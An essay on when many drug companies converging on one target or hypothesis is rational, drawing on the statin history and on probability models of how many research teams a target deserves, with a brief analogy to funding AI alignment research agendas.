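# When convergence on one drug target or research hypothesis is rational

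## What a crowded drug target is and why crowds form

A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug acts on to change the course of a disease. Companies choose their targets separately, yet they often choose the same ones. LifeSciVC's *Biotech Wisdom Of The Crowds* (2025), a venture capitalist's blog post, counted more than 200 obesity programmes in May 2025 that targeted the receptor for the gut hormone GLP-1. Convergence here means that many teams work on one target, for whatever reason. Some crowds have produced several good drugs, while others have enrolled thousands of patients in clinical trials without producing any. Research funders would like to know early which kind of crowd they are looking at.

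### From target to approval

A company that has chosen a target looks for a molecule that acts on it, then tests the molecule in the laboratory and in animals. This preclinical stage answers basic questions about safety. In the United States, the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the medicines regulator, which has 30 days to let trials in people begin or put them on hold.

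Trials run in three phases, and the FDA's public guide *Step 3* gives rough numbers for each. Phase 1 takes several months and enrols 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a dose that the body tolerates. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients, for a first look at whether it works and more data on side effects. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years and is large enough to show whether the drug helps. A company that completes Phase 3 then files for approval, normally with results from two large controlled trials.

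Most drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so six or seven in every hundred that enter trials pass all three. These figures are rough, and other estimates of phase 3 success are much higher. Lloyd (2026), in *Pharma R&D Annual Review 2026*, puts the share of drugs that get from first human trial to market below 1%. That is hard to reconcile with the FDA's rates, or with the estimate in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* that about 4 in 100 programmes yield a licensed drug, even counting from the preclinical stage. Getting from phase 1 to launch takes ten years on average, according to McKinsey's *Charting the path to patients*.

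A drug can fail for two reasons. The molecule may be poor, for example too toxic or too weak. This risk is team-specific, since another company's molecule might do better. Or the target may turn out not to matter to the disease, a risk shared by every team working on it, because every drug against that target then fails, however well made. Phase 1 trials give little information about this shared risk, phase 2 trials give a first hint, and a successful phase 3 trial largely settles it. Researchers use the term "validation" for evidence in people that acting on the target changes the disease. Several years can pass between the phase 2 hint and the phase 3 result, which gives a crowd time to form.

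The first approved drug that works through a given target is called first-in-class, and later ones are called follow-on drugs, or "me-too" drugs by their critics. The FDA approved Prozac, the first-in-class antidepressant that blocks serotonin reuptake, in December 1987, and Zoloft followed four years later. In *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, DiMasi and Paquette (2004) found 235 follow-on drugs in 72 classes whose first member reached the US market between 1960 and 1998. The median class had three drugs and the largest had 16. The median time before a first-in-class drug faced a follow-on fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 1.2 years in the late 1990s.

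### How concentrated the pipeline is

L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* measures crowding using the data company Citeline's database of drugs in development. At the end of 2024, about 10,000 drugs with a known target were in preclinical or clinical work. Because some act on more than one target, they made up about 13,600 drug-target pairs. Thirty-seven targets, about 2% of the total, had 50 or more drugs each and together accounted for about a quarter of the pairs. Most targets (83%) had fewer than ten drugs each.

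Lloyd, who works at Citeline, has since published counts from the same database for January 2026:

| Target | Main use of the drugs | Drugs at end of 2024, L.E.K. Consulting | Drugs in January 2026, Lloyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | Cancer | 208 | 307 |
| GLP-1R | Diabetes and obesity | 208 | 297 |
| PD-1 | Cancer | 194 | 259 |
| PD-L1 | Cancer | 191 | 195 |
| TIGIT | Cancer | 50 | Not in the top 25 |

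Part of the gap between the two columns comes from a difference in counting rather than growth, since Lloyd's own figures for January 2025 are 248 drugs for EGFR and 223 for GLP-1R. L.E.K. also left out about 11,000 drugs for which the database specifies no target, so its "quarter of the pipeline" is a quarter of the drugs with a specified target.

New targets have become scarcer. L.E.K. found that about 100 entered the pipeline each year a decade ago and about 30 in 2024, although the pipeline had nearly doubled. The decline looks well supported, but its size is uncertain. Lloyd reports 41 new targets for 2025, a historic low, but Lloyd's chart appears to show 72 for 2024, more than twice L.E.K.'s number. The total number of targets being worked on still reached a record 2,117. New targets are also uncommon in early trials. Companies began roughly 3,800 phase 1 programmes with a disclosed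 target between 2021 and 2025, and according to L.E.K. Consulting's *The New Geography of Biopharma Innovation* (2026), about 520 of them, or one in seven, pursued a target or combination of targets that was new to the pipeline.

L.E.K., a consultancy that advises drug companies on strategy, argues for more investment in novel targets. Its counts are useful even to readers who reject that argument, but they are not enough to establish its conclusion that the present focus leads to "inefficient capital deployment". That would require knowing what the 208th drug against GLP-1R is likely to add and what the same money would have bought elsewhere. L.E.K. acknowledges in the 2026 analysis that crowding can help to validate the most workable targets.

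### Four ways to get a crowd

Much writing on the subject defines herding as any large enough crowd. *Human and financial consequences of herding in oncology drug development* (Zhang, Osipenko and Hickman, 2026) uses the term when five or more companies compete on an identical target. McKinsey sets the threshold at more than five drugs per target, and by that definition the herded share of the ten largest companies' pipelines rose from 16% in 2000 to 68% in 2020. Economists usually use the word more narrowly, for teams that enter because others have entered and would not have done so on their own evidence. A count of companies or drugs cannot show herding in this narrower sense, because at least four different causes can produce the same count.

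One cause of crowding is good evidence that every company can see. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* observes that when a first-in-class drug succeeds in early development, a flurry of programmes on the same target and disease often follows. A company that knew the trial results but nothing about its rivals' plans would still want to enter. Good evidence is also scarce, so companies that each choose sensibly will keep choosing the same targets. McKinsey's *How biopharmaceutical leaders optimize their portfolio strategies* attributes crowding partly to a shortage of targets that are novel or biologically validated, and reports that only a quarter of the top companies' drugs have a target to themselves.

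Thin evidence can draw a crowd in the same way if it is public and exciting. In 2020 the drug company Roche presented a trial of 135 lung-cancer patients in which tumours responded in 31% of those who received its TIGIT drug on top of standard treatment, against 16% of those who received a placebo instead. With the patients split evenly, the difference between the two groups comes to about ten people. *The ballad of TIGIT*, an essay on the episode, describes how that result, together with an attractive theory of how the immune system works, set off a rush. Twenty companies that enter after reading such a result have not confirmed it independently, so they will all be wrong if it was a fluke. Zhang and colleagues found that no TIGIT drug had received marketing authorisation by November 2025. Entering on thin evidence can still be reasonable, since a small chance of a very valuable drug may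 justify a bet, but it is much harder to see how that chance justifies twenty nearly identical bets.

Companies also copy each other, taking a rival's entry as a reason to enter. This can be sensible, because the rival may know something they don't. In what economists call an information cascade, sensible people follow earlier choices, so their own choices stop revealing what they know. Copying is hard to prove in actual cases. Sixteen companies took drugs against a growth-factor receptor called IGF-1R into cancer trials, and all of them failed, after 183 trials and an estimated $1.63 billion or more. *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition* offers "herd instinct" as a possible explanation, but also suggests that the success of trastuzumab, an earlier cancer drug, may have raised expectations. In that case, each company could have drawn the same hopeful analogy without copying the others.

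DiMasi and Paquette found that, in drug classes that opened in the decade before their study, the vast majority of follow-on drugs were already in clinical trials before the FDA approved the first drug. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) drew the same conclusion from five decades of development and patent records: companies in a new class are mostly racing each other rather than waiting to imitate a product that has sold well. PhRMA, the industry's trade body, partly funded the later study. The finding rebuts the crudest criticism of me-too drugs, but it doesn't rule out subtler copying, since a company can imitate a rival's decision to start a programme years before anyone has a product to sell.

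The remaining cause is how the market rewards new drugs. Suppose four equally good drugs share sales of $10 billion a year, and a fifth company introduces another just like them. If doctors spread their prescriptions evenly and prices hold, the new drug earns $2 billion a year, nearly all of it taken from the other four. A few patients will tolerate the new drug better, but that benefit is worth far less than $2 billion a year. So the company is right to enter, on excellent evidence and without copying anybody, even though the money might have done more good on another disease. The market can also reward a company too little. If the fifth drug forces prices down, patients and insurers benefit, but the company that made it collects none of that benefit.

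The blog LifeSciVC defends crowds, granting that investors have "a powerful herding instinct" but arguing that good drugs emerge through competition among many entrants. It says that no founder ever pitches a second-in-class product, since each believes theirs will be better, and that mid- or late-stage trials show who was right only five to ten years after a start-up forms. The post also concedes that crowding leaves some diseases neglected, puts too many patients in trials of drugs that are unlikely to prove valuable, and spreads managers thinly over similar companies. In *Jia Jenny Liu on ‘Herding’ in Oncology Drug Development*, Liu, a cancer researcher, likewise says herding is not "inherently irrational". Liu describes patients with rare cancers and no real options who joined early trials of combined immunotherapies and are now in lasting remission, but also warns of near-identical programmes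 queuing for the same trial capacity.

### Why the headcount is not enough

GLP-1R and TIGIT both appear among L.E.K.'s 37 crowded targets. GLP-1R already had widely used drugs behind it while TIGIT had none, and an outsider could not tell them apart by counting programmes. A crowd can also have several causes. The first few companies may enter because of the evidence, the next ten because the market looks big enough to share, and the last few because so many competitors have already entered. It matters which of these reasons applies to the next team to join, and whether anyone can find out before the large trials have enrolled their patients.

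The time a drug class took to collect three FDA approvals fell from about 15 years in 1990–2003 to about two years in 2013–2021, according to PhRMA figures cited by LifeSciVC. When rivals are that close together, most of them must commit before the leader's decisive results arrive.

The usual cautionary example is the amyloid hypothesis, the idea that build-up of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta drives Alzheimer's disease. Research based on it has cost billions of dollars. *The ballad of TIGIT* calls the resulting drugs disappointments but allows that they may help in the early stages of the disease.

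Funders of AI alignment research face a similar problem. These foundations, government bodies and companies decide which teams to pay to study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many applicants may be working on one agenda, a line of research built on a single hypothesis about what will make AI systems safe. If the hypothesis is false, all of those teams will fail, however able they are, and the money spent on them will not have gone to anything else. If it is true but hard to put into practice, several teams may be well worth funding. Funders have less to go on than drug companies do, because alignment has no agreed test, like a phase 3 trial, that settles whether an agenda works. A drug company can also do well by taking sales from a rival, whereas a funder gains nothing when one of its grantees merely overtakes another, so it has to ask what the next team would add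 to those already at work.

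## How validation changes the odds for later teams: the statins

How much another team adds depends on how much its risks overlap with those of existing teams. Let v be the chance that the target is right, meaning that acting on it helps patients and does not itself cause unacceptable harm. All teams working on the target share this risk. Let q be the chance that one team's drug works if the target is right, which is specific to that team. A project's chance of success is then v × q.

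Suppose v is 30% and q is 40% for every team, so each has a 12% chance of success. If one team succeeds, the target must be right, which raises v to 100% and the other teams' chances to 40% without any improvement to their molecules. A failure is less informative. The target is wrong 70% of the time, and another 18% of the time the target is right but the drug is poor, so a team fails 88% of the time. After an unexplained failure, v falls to 18/88, or about 20%.

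| Outcome of a rival's project | v | q | Next team's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Failure, cause unknown | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Failure from a known fault in the molecule | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Success | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Validation is a rise in v towards 100%. It usually comes in steps, and q can rise as well when later teams learn from earlier mistakes. Validation took about twenty years for the statins, which lower cholesterol by blocking a liver enzyme called HMG-CoA reductase. For the target to be right, blocking the enzyme had to lower LDL, the particle that carries most cholesterol in the blood. Lowering LDL had to prevent heart attacks, and blocking the enzyme for years had to be safe.

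### Inherited high cholesterol

The earliest good evidence came from families. In 1939 the Norwegian physician Carl Müller described several families in which very high cholesterol and early heart attacks occurred together. Later work distinguished a severe form of the condition from a milder one (Endo, 2010, *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins*). People who inherit the faulty gene from one parent have cholesterol of 300 to 400 mg/dL and typically have heart attacks between the ages of 35 and 60. Those who inherit it from both parents have about 800 mg/dL from birth and can have heart attacks at age five.

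Population surveys had also linked cholesterol to heart disease, but differences in diet or other factors could have explained the link. A gene that raises cholesterol from birth is stronger evidence, especially when two copies do more damage than one. Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein, at the University of Texas, then worked out the mechanism. In 1973 they showed that cells from patients with the faulty gene fail to control HMG-CoA reductase properly, and in 1974 they discovered the LDL receptor, a molecule on the cell surface that removes LDL from the blood. The patients' receptors are missing or faulty, so LDL builds up.

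All this made it likely that LDL causes heart attacks, but it was unclear whether a drug could lower it safely, and the record was poor. In the 1950s and 1960s, many companies looked for a molecule that would block one of the roughly 30 steps by which the body makes cholesterol. One such drug, triparanol, went on sale in the United States in 1959 and left the market in 1962. It caused cataracts, and the FDA found that the manufacturer had omitted cataracts in rats and dogs from its laboratory data, according to Junod (2007), in *Statins*. Triparanol blocked a step near the end of the process, so fatty substances made in the earlier steps built up. That was a reason to try blocking an earlier step, but many doctors concluded that interfering with cholesterol at all was dangerous.

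### Compactin and the scare of 1980

Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, began screening fungi in April 1971 for a substance that blocks HMG-CoA reductase. His first find, citrinin, blocked the enzyme and lowered cholesterol in rats, but he set it aside because it damaged the kidneys. This was a failure of q and gave no evidence about whether the enzyme was a good target. In July 1973 his group isolated a better compound, compactin.

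In compactin's first animal test, in 1974, Sankyo's biologists fed it to rats for a week, and the rats' cholesterol did not fall. The British company Beecham had found the same compound independently, got the same result in rats and never developed it for cholesterol. Endo spent two years looking for the reason. Rats given compactin repeatedly make eight to ten times as much of the enzyme it blocks, which cancels the drug's effect. Laying hens do not, and in 1976 their cholesterol halved within a month. Dogs and monkeys responded too. If Beecham had been the only company working on compactin, the target would have looked wrong, when the problem was the choice of test animal.

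Merck signed an agreement with Sankyo in July 1976 and obtained samples of compactin and confidential data. By early 1978 many companies were searching microbes for similar compounds, according to a speech by Goldstein printed in the Lasker Foundation's *Endo, Akira*. They had little evidence beyond animal results, and the first approval was still nine years away. But a microbe search costs far less than a large trial, so even a modest v could justify joining at that stage. In February 1979 Merck isolated lovastatin, which differs from compactin by four atoms. Endo, by then at a university, found the same molecule in a different mould that month.

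In February 1978 Akira Yamamoto, a physician in Osaka, gave compactin without Sankyo's approval to an 18-year-old woman with the severe inherited condition. Her cholesterol fell from 1,000 to about 700 mg/dL, but she developed muscle damage, which went away when she stopped taking the drug. In eight more patients, cholesterol fell by about 30% on average, with no severe side effects. Sankyo started formal trials later that year and by the summer of 1979 had reached phase 2 at twelve hospitals.

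In August 1980, Sankyo abandoned compactin. Word spread that dogs had developed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, after two years on 100 or 200 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Endo argues that these doses were about 200 times what patients needed, and reports that dogs on 20 mg stayed healthy. But he had a stake in compactin because he discovered it, his information about the dogs came from private conversations, and Sankyo gave outsiders no data to check.

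Merck began testing lovastatin in people in April 1980 and stopped in September because of the rumour that compactin caused tumours. It could not tell whether q or v had fallen. If the tumours came from some peculiarity of compactin, Sankyo's q had fallen, and Merck's might have too because the two molecules were nearly identical. If blocking the enzyme caused cancer, v was close to zero and no statin would be viable.

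Researchers outside the two companies did much to resolve this. In 1981 Brown and Goldstein showed in dogs that lovastatin makes the liver produce more LDL receptors. These receptors take LDL out of the blood and deliver its cholesterol to the liver cells, which explained how a drug could lower LDL in the blood without depriving the cells of cholesterol. The same year Hiroshi Mabuchi's group in Kanazawa reported that compactin had lowered LDL by an average of 30% in patients with the milder inherited form. In July 1982 Merck supplied lovastatin to academic physicians in Oregon and Texas. The Oregon patients had cholesterol above 400 mg/dL and had already failed on existing treatments, so they had more reason than most to accept an unknown risk. Junod, who was the FDA's historian, credits the agency with keeping the drug in development, while the Lasker Foundation stresses the urging of outside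 experts. Merck resumed large trials in 1984 alongside long-term studies in dogs, and no tumours appeared.

Sankyo applied the lesson to its next statin, pravastatin, by testing it in animals at no more than 25 mg per kilogram a day. Here the earlier failure raised q, although a lower test dose also makes it easier to miss a real hazard.

### Approval before proof

By the early 1980s, it was clear that blocking the enzyme lowered LDL, but much less clear that lowering LDL with a drug helped patients. In a World Health Organization trial published in 1978, 128 of the 5,331 men who took clofibrate, an older cholesterol drug, died during the study, compared with 87 of 5,296 in the control group. The result spread pessimism about lowering cholesterol with drugs.

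A trial published in January 1984 followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. Those who took cholestyramine, a resin that traps bile acids in the gut, had 19% fewer heart attacks and deaths from heart disease than those on placebo. Deaths from all causes barely differed, with 68 in the cholestyramine group and 71 in the placebo group. Cholestyramine does not act on HMG-CoA reductase, but the trial still raised v for the statins because both kinds of drug depended on the link between LDL and heart disease. Junod reports that the trial, together with Brown and Goldstein's work, drew companies back to cholesterol drugs.

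The FDA approved lovastatin on 1 September 1987, 290 days after Merck filed. It accepted lower LDL as a surrogate, a laboratory measure used in place of the outcome patients care about. According to the label, nobody had yet established an effect on heart disease or death. Merck's second statin, simvastatin, was about a year behind, and Squibb had pravastatin in phase 3, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that month. Squibb and later entrants could therefore aim for approval on LDL alone, which made their trials shorter and their odds better. By the end of 1993 four statins were on sale in the United States, and no large trial had yet shown that any of them saved lives.

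The success of the statins may look predictable only because it happened. Serious people doubted it at the time. *Should there be a moratorium on the use of cholesterol lowering drugs?* (Davey Smith and Pekkanen, 1992) pooled trials in people who mostly had no heart disease. Patients who took cholesterol drugs had lower odds of dying from heart disease than the control groups (odds ratio 0.72), but higher odds of dying from anything else (1.59). Overall, deaths were slightly more common with the drugs (1.16), a difference that chance could explain. The only statin in the analysis was lovastatin, with one year of data: 33 deaths among 6,582 patients on the drug and 3 among 1,663 on placebo. If lovastatin had no effect on mortality, chance alone would produce a split at least that unfavourable about one time in 20. Davey Smith and Pekkanen recommended that, except in severe inherited disease,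 doctors wait for the results of the large statin trials before using the drugs generally.

There was also reason to distrust the literature. *Cholesterol lowering trials in coronary heart disease* (1992) compared 22 controlled trials and found that researchers cited a trial almost six times as often if its directors thought it supported cholesterol lowering. Anyone who relied on the citations would have overestimated v.

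The decisive test came in November 1994. *Randomised trial of cholesterol lowering in 4444 patients with coronary heart disease* (1994), usually called 4S, reported on patients who had angina or a previous heart attack and whose cholesterol stayed high on a diet. Doctors gave them simvastatin or a placebo at random, and neither doctors nor patients knew which. Doctors started simvastatin at 20 mg a day and doubled the dose if cholesterol did not fall far enough, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study Group* (2010).

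After a median of 5.4 years, 256 patients on placebo had died and 182 on simvastatin, a 30% reduction in risk. Treating about 30 people prevented one death. Heart disease killed 189 patients on placebo and 111 on simvastatin. Deaths from causes unrelated to the heart and blood vessels, which had been the main worry, were 49 on placebo and 46 on simvastatin. Some doubters changed their minds. Michael Oliver, a cardiologist, had published *Reducing cholesterol does not reduce mortality* in 1988. By 1995, as *Extrapolating results of trial of simvastatin gives room for doubt* acknowledges, Oliver and colleagues were arguing for treating patients who already had heart disease.

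4S only partly resolved the 1992 objection, which concerned people without heart disease. A year later, a Scottish trial of 6,595 men who had never had a heart attack resolved much of the rest by showing that pravastatin reduced coronary events by nearly a third.

A careful reader in 1992 could have judged v well to a degree. In Davey Smith and Pekkanen's own figures, diets that lowered cholesterol cut deaths from heart disease by about as much as the drugs did, but without a clear rise in other deaths (odds ratio 1.07). This suggested that the harm came from particular drugs, mostly older ones, rather than from lowering cholesterol itself. The diet trials had weaknesses, as the article pointed out, and they could not rule out some hazard common to all statins. The reader would therefore have been fairly confident about the benefit to the heart but unsure about long-term safety. Approving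 another statin on LDL alone would not have settled the safety question, but a large trial of any one statin would have gone a long way towards settling it for all of them.

Surrogate measures sometimes mislead. Torcetrapib lowered LDL and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, but Pfizer abandoned it in 2006 because more patients died with it than without it.

### What the later statins added, and what one of them cost

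After 4S, a new statin carried little shared risk. The remaining uncertainty was mostly about q, and partly about whether patients needed another statin.

Atorvastatin is the best argument that they did. Chemists at the American company Parke-Davis first made it in the mid-1980s, before lovastatin's approval, and it became the fifth statin on the US market at the end of 1996. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which by then sold pravastatin, paid for PROVE-IT, a head-to-head trial it designed to show that pravastatin was no worse than atorvastatin. The researchers enrolled 4,162 patients within ten days of a heart attack or an episode of unstable angina, and gave them either 40 mg of pravastatin or 80 mg of atorvastatin a day.

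The results, published in 2004, favoured the rival, atorvastatin. Median LDL was 95 mg/dL on pravastatin and 62 on atorvastatin. Within two years, 26.3% of the pravastatin group had died or had a heart attack, stroke or other major cardiovascular event, compared with 22.4% of the atorvastatin group. For about every 26 patients treated with atorvastatin instead of pravastatin, an already established statin, one more avoided such an outcome.

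PROVE-IT compared a standard dose of one drug with a high dose of another, so it mainly shows that lowering LDL further is better. Doctors could not always get the same effect by giving more of an older statin. In 2011, for example, the FDA advised against starting patients on 80 mg of simvastatin because that dose damaged muscle too often. Atorvastatin's contribution was to lower LDL substantially at a dose most people could tolerate.

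Bayer launched cerivastatin, which had the same target as the other statins, in 1997. It withdrew the drug in August 2001, after reports of 52 deaths among users, mainly from rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. The risk was greatest at high doses and in patients who also took gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug. Other statins can cause the same injury, but it was far more common with cerivastatin. FDA scientists had described a dozen cases in patients taking lovastatin with gemfibrozil in 1990. Doctors moved patients to other statins, and the withdrawal gave no grounds to conclude that HMG-CoA reductase was a bad target.

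Failures like this one are worse for patients once a class has good drugs in it. Someone who took cerivastatin in 2000 could have taken a statin with years of trial evidence instead, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease gives up little by taking an untested drug.

Pooled data later strengthened the distinction between target and molecule. In 2005 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists, an international group that combines individual patients' records from statin trials, published an analysis of 14 trials and about 90,000 people. Major vascular events fell by about 21% and deaths from any cause by 12% for each 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) by which a statin lowered LDL. Cancer rates did not rise. In 2010 the group added trials, including PROVE-IT, that compared stronger with weaker statin treatment, and found that stronger treatment cut major vascular events by a further 15%. How far a statin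 lowers LDL therefore predicts much of its benefit. A company entering late could forecast its drug's benefits from a short trial, but cerivastatin shows that it could not forecast the harms in the same way.

### Genetic evidence before any drug exists

The families that Müller described gave evidence about LDL decades before anyone had a statin. Geneticists can now look for similar evidence about almost any target. Some people inherit a gene variant that makes a protein slightly more or less active from birth. Which variant a child inherits is close to random, so carriers and non-carriers should be alike in most other ways. If carriers get less of a disease, a drug that imitates the variant may prevent it. The standard example of this approach succeeding is PCSK9, a protein that destroys LDL receptors. People born with a weakened version have low LDL and few heart attacks, and companies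 later developed drugs that block the protein.

This kind of evidence bears on v but hardly on q, because genetic variants don't reveal whether a particular molecule will be toxic. It is also a poor predictor of how strong a drug's effect will be. Common variants in the gene for HMG-CoA reductase change LDL only slightly, whereas statins lower it substantially.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues compared how often target-indication pairs with and without genetic support got from phase 1 to the market. They took 29,476 pairs from Citeline's database, covering programmes added since 2000, and matched them against about 82,000 published links between a gene and a trait. They counted a pair as supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one, which was true of 7.3% of pairs.

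Supported pairs succeeded 2.6 times as often. Under the paper's assumption that about 10% of all clinical programmes succeed, roughly 23% of supported programmes and 9% of unsupported ones would succeed. The ratio rose to 3.7 for evidence from diseases caused by a single gene, where researchers can be surer which gene is responsible. Support made the most difference in phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works, and the least in phase 1. We would expect this pattern if genetic evidence raises v without changing q.

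Other analyses also found an advantage for targets with genetic support. An earlier study by some of the same researchers estimated it at about twofold. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies*, published later in 2024, found that targets were 2.84 times as likely to reach approval when the support came from variants that probably damage the protein itself. With weaker evidence, from variants that seem to alter a gene's activity, the ratio was 1.57. Both 2024 papers used Citeline's data, so the second is only partly an independent check.

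The main weakness is that researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had begun, and sometimes after the drugs were on sale. For example, geneticists linked variants in the statins' target gene to LDL about twenty years after lovastatin's approval. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that it remains unclear how much such evidence helps a company that uses it to choose a target in advance, and it calls PCSK9 an outlier.

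Many genetic links have also not led to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of the 19 genes that cause rare inherited forms of the disease are targets of marketed drugs. Of 217 genes that large population studies had linked to diabetes before 2020, only one additional gene was a target of a marketed drug.

Public genetic evidence more than doubles a drug programme's odds of success, but so far few companies have followed it. Among programmes in clinical trials, 4.8% had genetic support, hardly more than the 4.2% among those that companies had abandoned. Even for targets that already had both a drug in trials and a genetic link to some disease, companies had tried 17 unsupported indications for every supported one. This is partly because most of the genetic links were found recently. Acting on others may require a drug that boosts a protein, which is often harder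 to make than one that blocks it.

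## How many teams one target deserves

Genetic evidence and early trials can give a rough estimate of v, the chance that a target is right. How many teams the target deserves also depends on q, the chance that any one team succeeds if the target is right, and on what the teams could work on instead. The simplest version assumes that every team costs the same and has the same q, that the teams' results are independent if the target is right, and that only having at least one success matters.

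If the target is right, all n teams fail with probability (1 − q)^n. If it is wrong, they all fail for certain. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

v × [1 − (1 − q)^n]

The nth team makes a difference only if the target is right, the other n − 1 teams fail and the nth succeeds. So it adds:

v × q × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

This is the value of the marginal team, the next one to join. A funder with a fixed budget should send each team wherever this value is largest. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) derives a similar rule: a problem should gain scientists until the next one would add less than the cost, given those already there.

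### A crowded target against an empty one

Suppose three targets all have q = 0.2, and each is for a different disease, all equally worth treating. One target has strong evidence (v = 0.9), one has moderate evidence (v = 0.3), and the third is untried and unlikely to work (v = 0.1).

| Team | Adds at v = 0.9 | Adds at v = 0.3 | Adds at v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.180 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| 2nd | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
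| 5th | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| 6th | 0.059 | 0.0197 | 0.007 |
| 10th | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 11th | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The first team on the long shot adds 0.02 to the chance of producing a drug. The tenth team on the strong target adds more than that and the eleventh adds less, so the strong target should get ten teams before the long shot gets one. By the same comparison, the moderate target should get five. Ten teams give the strong target a 0.80 chance of producing a drug, and no number of teams can raise that above 0.9.

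These counts depend heavily on q. If each team had an even chance of success on a right target (q = 0.5), the strong target would deserve only four teams before the long shot got its first, because one of the four would probably succeed if the target were right. If q were 0.05, the strong target would deserve 43 teams. Large crowds make the most sense when the evidence for the target is good but a workable drug is hard to make.

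They also depend on the targets serving different diseases. If the strong target and the long shot were both targets for the same disease, a success on the long shot would add nothing whenever the strong target had already succeeded. With ten teams on the strong target, the long shot's first team would add about 0.004 instead of 0.02. The strong target would deserve 20 teams before the long shot deserved one, and the moderate target would deserve seven.

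### What the next team can expect to earn

A company deciding whether to become the tenth team on the strong target considers its own expected winnings rather than how much it adds to the chance of success. Suppose a success is worth 1 and the winners share it equally. Ten teams have a 0.80 chance of producing at least one winner, so each expects to win 0.080, but the tenth team adds only 0.024 to that chance. The other 0.056 comes from the nine existing teams, whose expected winnings fall from 0.087 each to 0.080. These figures would be the same if the first team to finish took the whole prize, as long as every team is equally likely to be first.

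Companies would keep joining until an equal share fell below the 0.02 that a lone team can expect on the long shot. That takes 44 teams at v = 0.9, where the best number is ten, and 14 teams at v = 0.3, where the best number is five. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) attribute the excess to each competitor wanting to be the one who solves the problem, when society only wants somebody to solve it.

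The comparison assumes that the winners collect the whole benefit of a new drug. If competition or price controls left them with 30% of it, the tenth team would expect 0.024, almost exactly what it adds, and at lower percentages too few companies might enter. A 30% share would correct the total amount of research but not its division among targets. A lone team on the long shot would expect only 0.006, so companies would still prefer the crowded target.

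When collaborators on a risky project cannot observe one another's effort, changing how they split the prize can help. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) shows that they will put in the efficient amount of effort if the one who makes the breakthrough gets a suitably different share from the rest.

### How credit divides scientists

Scientists compete for credit more than for sales, and philosophers of science have asked whether that competition divides them sensibly among research approaches. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods, one of which everyone agrees is more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they all pick the same one, and nobody finds the structure if it fails.

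Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with n workers as p(1 − e^(−kn)). This is the formula above, with p in place of v and e^(−k) in place of 1 − q. He assumes that the two methods cannot both work, so their chances add. With N workers, the best number to put on the better method is N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k), where p₁ and p₂ are the prospects of the better and the worse method. When N is small, it may be best to put everyone on the better method, but as N grows, the best division moves towards half and half.

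Kitcher then imagines a second community whose members want only to win a prize, and in which everyone working on a successful method is equally likely to get it. A chemist in this community will leave a crowded method for a less promising one if the smaller number of rivals makes up for the lower odds. With 20 workers, prospects of 0.3 and 0.1, and q = 0.2, the results are:

| How the chemists choose | Better method | Worse method | Chance of finding the structure |
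|---|---|---|---|
| Each picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 0.297 |
| Each maximises the chance of the prize | 18 | 2 | 0.331 |
| A planner divides them | 12 | 8 | 0.363 |

Scientists who want the prize divide themselves between two methods better than scientists who care only about the truth, but too many still choose the better method. They look at each method's average chance of success per worker, whereas a planner would look at how much one more worker would add to that method's chance of success. Kitcher shows that the scientists' division comes close to the planner's when the two methods have almost equal prospects and there are enough workers.

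Competition can also fail completely if a method needs several people to make any progress. A chemist who switches to it alone achieves nothing, so a large community can stay on the other method even though a group that switched together would do well. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director with the authority to move a whole group at once.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, gives a similar defence of the custom that whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and anyone who makes it later gets little. Strevens treats the custom as a way of allocating scientists among research programmes. He argues that it works best where a second success adds little to the first, which is also the assumption behind the marginal-team formula.

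Kitcher's prize-seekers need to know a great deal, including the prospects of each method and how many people are working on it. Kitcher defends this assumption as an ordinary idealisation. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, reply that the assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models are unrealistic and that the conclusions depend on them. When they weakened the assumptions in computer simulations, they found that the outcome could reverse. Their reply does not affect the calculation of the best division, but it undermines confidence that competition for credit will produce that division.

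### How failures should count

So far all the teams have started at once. If some have already failed, v is lower for the next one. After m independent failures with no known cause, Bayes' rule gives:

new v = v(1 − q)^m / [v(1 − q)^m + 1 − v]

With q = 0.2 the results are:

| Failures so far | v, starting from 0.9 | Next team's chance | v, starting from 0.3 | Next team's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
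| 0 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.149 | 0.12 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.098 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

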